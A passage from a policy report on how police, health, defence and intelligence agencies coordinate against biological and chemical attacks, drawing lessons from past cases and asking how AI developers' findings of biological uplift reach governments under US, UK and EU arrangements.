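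Findings about AI matter most for assessing technical feasibility. An assessor might dismiss a letter because its writer has no scientific training, which would be riskier if current models gave novices substantial help. Before the call begins, the FBI's specialists therefore need a rough idea of what the models can do, because nobody will have time to study an evaluation during a case.

Companies take part mainly by providing information. For example, federal guidance tells firms that make custom DNA to contact the FBI's local coordinator about suspicious orders. The FBI can also ask a firm for technical advice about its products, but the FBI judges credibility itself.

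### One outbreak, two investigations

Suppose patients now start arriving at the city's hospitals. Doctors report the cases to the health department, which sends samples to the Laboratory Response Network, a group of laboratories founded in 1999 by CDC, the FBI and an association of public health laboratories. The department's epidemiologists investigate the outbreak, and the FBI investigates a possible crime. The FBI and CDC have written a handbook on running the two investigations together, and they train public health and law enforcement staff in the same courses.

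Epidemiologists decide what counts as a case, look for more patients and ask each of them where they have been and whom they met. Detectives want much of the same information to find out where someone released the organism and who was there. An epidemiologist and a detective can therefore interview a patient together, which spares the patient a second interview and lets each investigator hear answers that the other might not have thought important. Detectives can then look for camera footage from a building that the patients all visited, and epidemiologists can look for more patients in a city that a suspect visited.

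Agencies share only some of what they know. Health officials can often begin by sharing case numbers, dates, places and laboratory results, and give patients' names only when investigators need them. The FBI tells health staff what they need to know to protect people, such as the likely organism, but it may hold back a suspect's name or how it found the suspect. Few local epidemiologists have clearance to read classified material, so someone may have to write an unclassified version for them.

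Medical confidentiality is one source of conflict. Federal privacy rules let a hospital give patient information to a public health authority without the patient's consent. The hospital may give it to the police only in certain circumstances, such as under a court order or to prevent a serious and imminent threat. It may also give it to federal officials doing lawful national security work. These rules permit disclosure but don't require it, so a cautious hospital can still refuse unless a court order or another law compels disclosure. Joint interviews raise a related problem, because a patient who was somewhere for an illegal reason may admit it to a nurse but lie to an agent. The epidemiologist may then need to ask the question alone, and the two agencies should agree beforehand on what she can pass on.

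The rules of evidence cause other difficulties. A court will want a record of everyone who handled a sample, known as the chain of custody. But the first samples in an outbreak come from doctors who are treating patients and have no reason to think about a trial. By the time anyone suspects a crime, the hospital may have used up or thrown away the samples. Investigators can ask the hospital to keep whatever is left and document it from then on, but a defence lawyer may still point to the gap in the earlier record. Cleaning a contaminated room protects people but also destroys evidence, so detectives need to take their samples first if this does not delay protecting the public.

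Disagreements over secrecy are harder to settle by procedure. Health officials want to tell the public early which symptoms to look for and where people may have caught the disease. Detectives may want to withhold a detail that only the attacker would know, or avoid alerting a suspect they have not yet found. The agencies have to weigh lives against the investigation each time, and they will probably do it faster if their staff already know one another.

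The armed forces support the civilian agencies. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, lists 57 specialised National Guard teams across the states and territories. Seventeen larger units, of 197 people each, can deploy in six hours to provide search and rescue, decontamination and emergency medical care. These units are better suited to a chemical release at a known location than to an outbreak in which patients have already gone home.

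Industry again provides information in this investigation, but less often voluntarily. Phone companies, shops and private laboratories hand over records that the authorities can legally demand. An AI company that held a suspect's conversations would be in much the same position.

### Germany and the European guidance

Germany's Federal Police leads a standing support network of CBRN specialists, known by its German abbreviation, UvB-CBRN. Its other members are the Federal Criminal Police Office, units of the armed forces, the Robert Koch Institute, which is the national public health institute, and the Federal Office for Radiation Protection. *Fit for purpose* (Birschwilks, Azimzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in Munich in November 2024 that the radiation office helped to organise, where the subjects included "radiological emergencies and malicious events". Germany's states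 run most of their own policing and disaster response, so a federal network is useful mainly for expertise and equipment that few states could maintain alone.

In the American procedure, the FBI chooses which agencies to call about each threat. The German network has fixed members, who can train together and learn whom to contact. But a fixed list reflects the threats its designers had in mind, and this one includes neither AI companies nor organisations that test AI models. Germany is more flexible at the political level. There it relies on ad hoc coordination and tries to keep ministries in their usual roles, according to Suárez Rodríguez, Limonier and colleagues (2024), *Guiding Document on cross-sectoral preparedness and response*.

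Joint Action TERROR, an EU-funded project on biological and chemical terrorism, ran from 2021 to 2024 and involved 17 European countries, including Britain. Its guidance makes 20 non-binding recommendations for cooperation between health, security and civil protection. The armed forces appear mostly as owners of laboratories and possible helpers. The evidence came from 33 survey responses from 14 countries, 19 interviews, a review of published documents, an exercise in Madrid and a workshop in Zagreb. Because the samples were small and respondents were often describing their own country's arrangements, the findings are more useful for identifying common problems than for estimating how common each one is.

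In just a third of the countries surveyed, all three sectors referred to a national plan for biological and chemical attacks. Some of the other countries may have had a plan that a sector didn't know about, which would be almost as bad in an emergency as having none. Experts at the workshop said that confidentiality, mostly in the security sector, hid some plans from people in other sectors who would need to work with them.

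Suárez Rodríguez and colleagues recommend that the sectors agree in advance on what counts as a suspicious case and when one sector must notify the others. They also want a common method for assessing threats, because each sector now has its own. They leave open whether a country should write a special plan for these attacks, as Belgium, the Netherlands and Slovenia have done, or rely on its general emergency plan, as Sweden does. A special plan can set out the criminal side of the response in detail, but people use a general plan regularly and are more likely to remember it under pressure.

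The information systems are also fragmented. At the European level, police exchange information through SIENA, health authorities through the Early Warning and Response System, and civil protection agencies through CECIS. EU law requires health officials to work with Europol, the EU's police agency, when they assess a serious cross-border health threat that comes from terrorism or crime. Within countries, however, experts told the project that there were too few tools for sharing information between sectors and that the existing ones often could not carry classified material. The guidance asks governments to connect their systems or build a shared one.

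Industry has only a small place in these arrangements. Private companies, pharmaceutical agencies, telecommunications and the mass media seemed to be missing from most of the national plans in the survey. Suárez Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that officials should be able to give outside experts limited access to their information systems, and that private organisations should help review the response after an event. Companies would then advise public authorities, which would still make the decisions. The guidance also includes a checklist item on whether planners have mapped the industries that use dangerous organisms or chemicals. AI developers may use neither, so a government could complete that item without contacting any of them.

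## How well has this coordination worked, and what happened when industry joined?

Chemical and biological attacks are rare, so police, health, defence and intelligence agencies have had few chances to show how well they work together. Some of the best-documented cases are chemical, but mostly the same agencies handle both kinds. In each case somebody had useful evidence early, and the outcome depended partly on how quickly that evidence reached someone who understood it and could act.

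### Japan before the Tokyo subway attack

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. By then, Japanese officials had been coming across signs of the group's weapons work for almost two years.

In the summer of 1993, people living near one of the group's Tokyo buildings complained of a foul smell. When members refused to let local environmental officials inspect the building, the officials took samples of fluid from outside. Years later, scientists found a harmless strain of anthrax bacteria, used in vaccines, in the fluid. The officials had treated the smell as a nuisance, and it seems nobody with a reason to suspect a weapon looked at the samples at the time.

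In June 1994 the group released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed seven people; an eighth died years later. Scientists identified the sarin within days, but detectives concentrated on a local man who had called the emergency services and kept chemicals at home. By November police scientists had found traces of a sarin by-product in soil near the group's compound, in a different prefecture. A newspaper reported this finding on 1 January 1995, and the group destroyed much of its stock. Police did not search the compound until 22 March, two days after the subway attack.

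Each prefecture had its own police force, and none was clearly responsible for connecting the deaths in one prefecture with the soil in another. Officers also hesitated to act against a registered religion. When they planned a search, they needed protective equipment and training from the armed forces, and group members serving in the armed forces reportedly warned their leaders. In October 1995 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee reported that American police and intelligence agencies had not considered the group dangerous before the attack, although it had been buying equipment in the United States.

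Japan changed its police law in 1996 so that forces could work across prefectural boundaries on such cases, which dealt with one cause of the delay. A rule sending unexplained chemical findings to a single national office might have helped more, because the police already had most of the evidence they needed by November 1994.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. A doctor in Florida suspected anthrax in the first patient to be diagnosed, and a state laboratory in the two-year-old Laboratory Response Network quickly confirmed it. Without that preparation, the patient's death might have been attributed to natural infection, and some officials at first suggested that he had caught the disease outdoors.

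The agencies did worse at protecting postal workers. On 15 October an aide opened a letter in Senator Tom Daschle's office, and congressional staff received tests and antibiotics almost at once. The letter had passed through the Brentwood sorting office in Washington, which stayed open until 21 October. Two of its workers died. CDC had advised that a sealed envelope was unlikely to endanger people who handled it, a reasonable view before the attacks that turned out to be wrong. An Army laboratory had examined the powder for the FBI and seen how easily it spread through the air. CDC's doctors needed this finding to decide who was at risk, but the FBI was treating the powder as evidence, and accounts differ on how fully and how soon the doctors learned what the laboratory had seen.

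Congress's audit agency later found that CDC had struggled to coordinate the federal health response while answering requests from state and local officials. The FBI and CDC expanded their joint training after the attacks.

The criminal investigation took much longer. The FBI spent years investigating an innocent scientist, and the government paid him a settlement in 2008. The Justice Department concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist who had helped the FBI analyse the letters and who died before he could stand trial. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the Justice Department was right, the FBI had shared evidence with the culprit because he was one of the few people qualified to examine it. The same problem could arise with any small group of trusted experts, including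 those who test AI models.

### Salisbury and Amesbury

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed with his daughter Yulia on a bench in Salisbury. The people who first treated them suspected an opioid overdose. Once police realised who Skripal was, they had reason to consider an attack, and counter-terrorism police took over within two days. Dstl's scientists at Porton Down, a few miles away, identified a nerve agent from the Novichok group, and the prime minister announced this on 12 March.

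Advice to the public came more slowly. It was 11 March before health officials told up to 500 people who had visited the same pub or restaurant that they should wash their clothes and belongings.

On 30 June Dawn Sturgess and Charlie Rowley fell ill in nearby Amesbury after handling a perfume bottle that contained the same poison. Responders again suspected drugs. Dstl's tests identified Novichok by 4 July, and Sturgess died four days later. Lord Hughes, a retired Supreme Court judge, led a public inquiry that reported in December 2025. He found that the police had wrongly described Sturgess as a drug user, but that no treatment could have saved her. He also criticised officials for not making regular written assessments of the risk to Skripal, although he thought only a new, hidden identity would have prevented the attack.

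Better coordination after Sturgess fell ill would therefore not have helped her, but it could have helped anyone else who touched the bottle. Officials advised people not to pick up discarded objects only after she fell ill, and her family's lawyers argued that this warning should have come much earlier. In March officials knew neither that the attackers had left a container behind nor that the danger was over.

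### An attacker who can change plans

It is harder to judge how well governments assess risk in advance, because nobody can check a score against attacks that have not happened, but reviewers can examine the method. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security finished a large bioterrorism assessment that compared 28 biological agents. Its analysts used an event tree, a diagram that divides an attack into stages such as choosing an agent, obtaining it and avoiding detection. Experts gave each branch a probability, and a computer multiplied the probabilities along every path and combined them with estimates of the harm.

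In 2008 a National Research Council committee advised the US Department of Homeland Security not to base decisions on its bioterrorism risk assessment in its existing form. The committee objected mainly to the use of fixed probabilities for attackers' choices. An attacker who sees that one route has become harder can take another, so these probabilities can change as defences improve. Engineers can use fixed probabilities for pump failures because repairing one pump does not make the others fail more often.

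Suppose attackers choose route A 80% of the time and route B 20% of the time, and either would cause 100 units of harm. The government then halves the harm from route A. If the probabilities stay the same, the expected harm falls from 100 to 60 (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100). But if attackers notice the change and all choose route B, the expected harm stays at 100.

The committee wanted analysts to model how attackers respond to defences, using a simpler model that other people could check. Some risk analysts disagreed, including Barry Ezell, Detlof von Winterfeldt and colleagues, who argued in 2010 that event trees were still useful if experts revised the probabilities when defences changed. Their argument had some merit. Real attackers often know little about the defences and may be attached to one plan, so assuming that they always find the best route can be as misleading as assuming that they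 never learn.

The department produced further assessments in 2008 and 2010 and explored ways to model attackers who adapt, but it seems to have kept event trees as its main method. In 2012 Congress's auditors found that it still lacked specific guidance for officials on using the results. Britain's two-year limit on its estimates for malicious attacks reduces the problem somewhat, because assessors must revisit their assumptions more often. The criticism also applies to AI safeguards. Someone blocked by one company's filter can try another company's model, so the filter may protect the public less than the first company's tests suggest.

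### Two influenza papers

In 2011 two groups of scientists, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers on how the H5N1 bird flu virus could become able to spread between mammals. They were trying to understand a natural threat, but governments thought others might misuse the results.

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Security was its main concern. In February 2012 participants at a World Health Organization meeting, many of them influenza specialists, instead favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. They thought the details would help countries recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses.

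The journals could have printed shortened papers while a trusted body sent the full versions to scientists and health officials who needed them, but nobody could set this up in time. Officials would have had to decide who qualified, how to keep hundreds of recipients from passing the papers on, and whether export and freedom-of-information laws allowed the scheme. The advisory board met again in March to consider revised papers, which made clearer how dangerous the viruses were. It also heard a confidential briefing. The board supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

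The scientists had cooperated throughout and even paused their research, so the delay had little to do with secrecy on their part. Governments had begun discussing publication only after the work was complete, by which point their only practical options were to publish everything or withhold the details from nearly everyone. The United States has since moved its controls to an earlier stage. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), a July 2026 policy limits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, broadly work that could make a pathogen more harmful. Officials acknowledge in the policy that stopping such research everywhere in the country would take a new law.

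### Sellers who must report within a day

The European Union took a more mechanical approach to explosives precursors, ordinary chemicals that people can also use to make bombs. A Norwegian case shows why a mechanical rule can help. In late 2010, Norwegian customs officers sent the domestic security service a list of people who had bought from a foreign chemical supplier. The list included Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in July 2011. The security service left the list for months. His purchase was small, and no rule required anyone to look at the list by a particular date. A government commission later found that better working methods could have brought him to the service's attention before the attack, though it could not say that this would have stopped him.

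Under an EU regulation that has applied since February 2021, sellers and online marketplaces must report a suspicious transaction or attempted purchase within 24 hours of deciding that it is suspicious. The regulation lists signs that a seller should consider, such as a customer who cannot explain what the product is for or who refuses to show identification. A seller may refuse the sale but must report it either way. Each country must run a contact point that takes reports at any hour.

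A shop assistant only has to notice something odd about a sale and report it, not decide whether the customer is a terrorist. Officers can then compare the name with other reports and police records. The regulation also requires governments to run awareness campaigns for sellers at least once a year, but it doesn't guarantee sellers a response to any particular report. It is hard to say how many attacks the system has prevented, because police rarely explain which tip started an investigation. The rule also depends on sellers noticing suspicious purchases, and an automated online shop may collect fewer clues about a customer than a person behind a counter would.

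### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order face a problem closer to that of AI companies. Their product is mostly harmless and useful, their customers are mostly scientists, and only specialists can recognise a dangerous request. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when researchers built poliovirus chemically. Private groups then wrote screening software, and companies and the government added measures in response to events. In 2009 several manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed to check both the ordered sequences and the customers.

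For years many experts preferred this voluntary system. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued for it on the grounds that regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when technology moves on. But under a voluntary system, careful companies pay for checks that their competitors can skip. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, told KPBS (2019) that the cost of making genes was falling while the cost of screening stayed fairly constant, because a highly paid employee has to investigate each possible match. If screening costs an average of $5 an order, for example, it adds 1% to a $500 order but 10% to a $50 one.

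The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* describes several tests in which researchers showed that a determined buyer could still obtain hazardous sequences, because some suppliers screened badly or not at all. These tests are more persuasive evidence than the consortium's membership list, since an attacker needs only one careless supplier.

AI executives joined the campaign for a law in June 2026 by signing an open letter. The full list of signatories, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), includes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. The heads of two DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed. Press reports differed on who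 had signed. Semafor named Amodei, Hassabis and Altman, while Mint named Suleyman instead of Hassabis.

The letter asked Congress to regulate sellers of DNA and of the machines that make it. Semafor misleadingly described it as a call for laws to prevent people from using AI to create bioweapons. The signatories wanted sellers to screen orders, check customers and keep records, so that investigators could trace a threat that no single order would reveal. They called the evidence about present-day risk from AI "genuinely mixed" and said that the case for screening did not depend on it. The AI companies' support is useful but required little of them, since the letter did not ask Congress to make them report anything.

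The main bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, was already before Congress. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced it on 29 January (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). It would direct the Commerce Department to make screening compulsory and would set up a place at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test biosecurity tools. A milder bill on voluntary standards had passed a House committee in April 2025 (The Deep Dive, *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress*). The letter's signatories wanted Congress to act "this session", but Fortune (2026) described the Senate bill as moving slowly. Another bill, H.R. 10197, reached the House on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (Policy Soup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026).

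The White House acted first, issuing a policy on 5 November for researchers who receive federal life-sciences funding, 15 months after the president's deadline. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the details. These researchers must buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it from certified suppliers. Suppliers must check their customers, keep records for at least eight years and screen orders with software that NIST has verified. The operators of that software will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. NIST will set the reporting timelines. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

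This is close to what Gronvall had asked for in 2019. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, the bioengineer Drew Endy welcomed the change from voluntary screening to verified compliance but doubted that NIST would receive enough money for the work. Gronvall pointed out that the policy leaves out machines already in use and other ways of altering organisms. The largest gap is that private companies and individuals without federal funding, probably including any lone attacker, can still buy from uncertified suppliers.

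Only legislation can close that gap nationally. California is considering its own bill, but a signatory of the June letter argued in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that buyers could easily get round a patchwork of state rules. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign firms would follow a federal law to keep their American customers, but warns that the industry could gain too much influence over its regulator. By 12 November Congress had not reconciled the two bills or passed either. The Nuclear Threat Initiative now hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027, so sponsors will probably have to introduce the bills again.

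### What an uplift finding lacks

Reporting seems to work best when people know what to report, whom to tell and how soon, and later learn whether their report was useful. The Japanese police had no clear recipient for evidence that crossed a boundary, and the Norwegian security service had no deadline. The rules for chemicals and DNA fill most of these gaps, although both do little to ensure feedback.

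| | Explosives precursors in the EU | Synthetic DNA under the new US policy | A finding of biological uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A sale that looks suspicious, with signs listed in law | A flagged order or an unresolved concern | Usually a threshold that the developer chose |
| Recipient | A national contact point | Federal authorities such as the FBI | Several agencies, each with a use for part of it |
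| Deadline | 24 hours | NIST will set it | No single event that starts the clock |
| Feedback | General training, but no promised answer | NIST tests the screening software | More trials, and rarely a real case |

Governments could require a developer to write to a single named office within, say, two weeks of completing a test. The developer might dispute when the test was complete, but tax authorities and financial regulators routinely handle similar disputes.

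A reporting trigger is harder to define for uplift than for sequence matches. A sequence either closely matches a listed pathogen or it doesn't, and a specialist can usually resolve a doubtful match within days. Uplift is a matter of degree, and even Hong's trial left its size very uncertain. If the rule required a report whenever uplift exceeded 1.5 times, for example, a developer with Hong's result wouldn't know whether it applied. Such a rule would also reward small trials, because a company that tested fewer people would be less likely to find clear evidence of uplift. A rule that required developers to report every serious uplift trial, whatever its result, would avoid these problems. The reports would include each trial's size and design.

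Feedback is the most difficult of the four to supply. NIST can send a DNA supplier a test order and see whether the supplier's software catches it. Nobody can check a prediction about biological attacks this way, and several years without an attack would prove little, because attacks were already rare. To learn whether help in the laboratory matters to people who intend harm, a developer would need police and intelligence agencies to tell it what such people have tried and where they got stuck.

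## What do AI developers tell governments, and which bodies receive it?

The new American policy will require a DNA supplier to report an order to a federal authority if it cannot resolve its concerns about that order. No comparable federal rule applies to a developer that finds its model helps novices with biology. The developer may share the result with several public bodies under different arrangements, most of which are voluntary.

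If an uplift trial finishes a month before a model's planned release and suggests that the model gives substantial help, the developer's safety staff read the result first and choose the safeguards. The company usually publishes a summary in a system card, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5. How much more a government learns depends on where the company sells the model and what it has agreed to.

| Route | What the developer shares | When | Compulsory? |
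|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Access to the model, and sometimes to its safeguards, for testing | Often before release | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Access to the model for tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks | Before release | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Access to models with advanced hacking abilities | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | No |
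| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Reports on risks, tests and safeguards, and on serious incidents | Around the time of release, or within days of an incident | The Act is; the code is one way to comply with it |

### Testing by agreement

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's science and technology department. Developers let its staff use their models, often before release. The staff run their own tests and tell the company what they found. AISI also publishes some results. It is not a regulator, so it cannot stop a release, and no British law requires companies to take part.

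CAISI, its American counterpart, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It has voluntary agreements to test major developers' models before release, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic signed up in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined by June 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

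Both institutes can start work while the company can still change its product. In June 2025 OpenAI expected its next models to give meaningful help to novices with some relevant training. It was already working with both institutes on how to test the models and prepare safeguards, according to *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons* (Jackson, 2025). By contrast, governments discussed publication of the two influenza papers only after the scientists had finished.

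Developers mainly give the institutes the model rather than their own findings. Government testers can run benchmarks and have experts probe the model within weeks, but they could not repeat a laboratory trial like Hong's in that time. For that kind of evidence they need the company's data, and the published descriptions of the agreements don't make clear whether a company must share it.

CAISI is also in a weak position to use what it receives. According to an Associated Press report from November 2026, carried in Independent en Español as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, it has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. It hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The office, recently renamed CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research, and in August members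 of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

Some critics fear that officials will now alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the office more money and attention. Both could happen. A serious finding might reach a decision-maker faster, but a health agency that later received a summary would have more reason to wonder what officials had removed.

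Britain is spending more. In October 2026 the government announced an extra £120 million for AISI, according to Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*. (The article gives the sums in euros, but its conversion into dollars fits pounds.)

### The June order and its gap

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets out how AI developers can voluntarily submit models to the US government. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides this with the help of a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it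 to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government can choose together. The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval.

It does not mention biology. Officials finished the detailed framework by early August, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) likewise describes it as a test of hacking. Outsiders could not check this in September because the White House had still not released the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say whether a company took part. Sam Altman did say that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive".

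The gap may matter less than it seems for general-purpose models, since one that is very good at hacking will probably have a lot of biological knowledge too. Once the government has access, its biologists could also test the model if the confidentiality and use terms allow it. A specialised biology model that can't hack well would fall outside the order, however dangerous it was. No model enters the process because its developer discovers biological uplift. The CAISI agreements are therefore still the main federal route for biology. Davis Wright Tremaine thought agencies would probably build on CAISI's existing evaluations when they carried out the order.

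In September several leading companies also signed a White House accord on their internal controls. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that the accord is voluntary and doesn't require them to publish audit results.

On the day of the June order, OpenAI called for mandatory testing by CAISI. The Decoder suspected that OpenAI's motives mixed real concern with self-interest, because large companies can bear the cost of such reviews more easily than small ones. On 10 November Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make developers give the NSA access to their models before release, and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the reviews would cover whether models could help with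 chemical, biological and radiological weapons, as well as cyber threats. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more, and a company could generally release the model only after following the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway.

The bill would require a company's biological test results to be shared with the NSA, an intelligence agency. The NSA knows far more about computer networks than about laboratories, so it would need help from health or defence scientists to judge the results.

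California already imposes a narrower duty. Under a state law in force since January 2026, the largest developers must send summaries of certain risk assessments to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months. The assessments cover catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its own models, which under the law include expert-level help with biological weapons. The office is well placed to receive them because it plans for disasters of all kinds, but it would have to find biologists to interpret an uplift trial.

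### What European law requires

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a developer to report a finding of uplift. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching this threshold. It must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

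The code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess every such model for four kinds of risk, including help with CBRN weapons. For each model, they send the AI Office a report on the risks they considered, the tests they ran, the safeguards they chose and why they think the remaining risk is acceptable. Most large American developers signed. Meta refused, so it has to show another way that it meets the law.

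The developer in the example would therefore have to account for its trial in a report to the AI Office, normally by the time the model went on sale in Europe. This is later than AISI or CAISI would usually start testing, and too late for officials to have much influence on the design of the safeguards. But the report would contain the company's reasoning and results, which officials could not learn from access to the model alone.

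The deadlines for incidents are tighter, and signatories have between two and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. But the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or the disruption of essential infrastructure, so a trial in which volunteers did well at harmless tasks does not count as one, even if the result is alarming.

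The AI Office supervises companies that sell a product, and it must protect their trade secrets. The EU AI Act leaves national security to the member states and does not set up a routine procedure for passing findings about biological capabilities to their police, health or intelligence agencies. A laboratory in the German CBRN support network, for example, would not normally see a company's report to the AI Office. British agencies would not see it either unless the company or the AI Office shared it.

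### Which details go to whom

A developer that wants to tell a government about its trial has to decide how much to say. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, has proposed sorting the details into tiers. It is concerned about information hazards and "attention hazards", where a report contains no dangerous instructions but gives someone the idea of trying to cause harm. The table summarises the Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*.

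| Who may see it | Which details | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, participants' backgrounds, main results and limitations; usually the models tested and some sample tasks | Outsiders can judge the work and build on it, at little risk |
| Trusted networks, such as relevant government agencies, other developers and chosen researchers | Full methods, detailed interpretation, techniques that made the model more capable, and complete accounts of who might attack and how | Specialists can check and improve the tests, but publication could guide an attacker |
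| The people responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the developer and, "when appropriate", government agencies | A specific weakness in a named model, training data and private test sets | Someone could exploit the weakness directly, and few people need to know it |

Under this scheme, the public would learn how many people took part in the trial, which models they used and roughly how much better the AI group did. That would be enough for a minister to decide whether to give the subject more attention. A trusted agency could also learn which kinds of task the model helped with most and what the company thought this meant for a real attack. A health planner would need these further details to choose which defences to strengthen.

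These are defaults, and a bad enough result can move a detail into a more restricted group. Researchers would normally name the model they tested, but not if it had an unfixed weakness that could significantly raise the risk. The developer could share that weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Experts the Forum consulted disagreed about some items. Many wanted researchers to publish how they had made a model more capable during testing, because a result is hard to interpret without this.

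Some experts also argue that companies should disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense because such a report gives an attacker little, and outsiders need to be able to check it. When a model crosses a danger threshold, the company may publish only an overall level of risk. Officials who rely on public reports would then see good evidence for reassuring results and hardly any for worrying ones. They might reasonably trust the reassuring results more, even if secrecy was the only reason for the difference, and that would be a mistake. Government access to the restricted details therefore matters most when the result is bad.

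The scheme is a reasonable guide to what companies can safely share, but it does not require them to share anything, so a company could follow it without contacting any government. The Frontier Model Forum does not name the relevant agencies, set a deadline or explain who decides when telling a government is "appropriate".

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to share information with governments and other companies about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. President Trump later revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had made some reporting compulsory, but the voluntary commitments remained. There has been one large attempt to check whether companies keep their promises in this area.

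*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gives each company one point for every question answered by evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. The researchers searched for this evidence by hand and with an AI search tool, and ignored leaks and press reports. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum.

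Four of the questions covered whether a company shared information with other companies, whether it shared information with governments, whether it had set up or joined a forum for sharing, and whether that forum passed on information about risks. A company could presumably earn the points for the last two largely by joining the Frontier Model Forum, which may partly explain why the forum's members did well overall.

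For biology, the method has a more serious weakness, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A company that privately told a government about a dangerous capability and published nothing would get no point, while another might get the point for a sentence on its website about working with public agencies. The scores therefore measure public evidence of sharing, and a responsible company would be least likely to publish the most useful reports about biological uplift.

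The researchers suggest that future commitments should say exactly what a company has to do and require it to report publicly on its progress, for example after six months. They don't think companies should reveal everything. For uplift findings, a developer could publish how many it had sent to governments, which agencies received them and how long each took to arrive, without revealing what they contained. Anyone could then check whether a company that claims to share a lot actually does.

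### An office to pass findings on

Even when a developer reports a finding to a government, the finding may stay with the office that received it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a solution based on how people report software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker in private, sometimes through a coordinating body, and waits for a repair before publishing, which gives defenders a head start.

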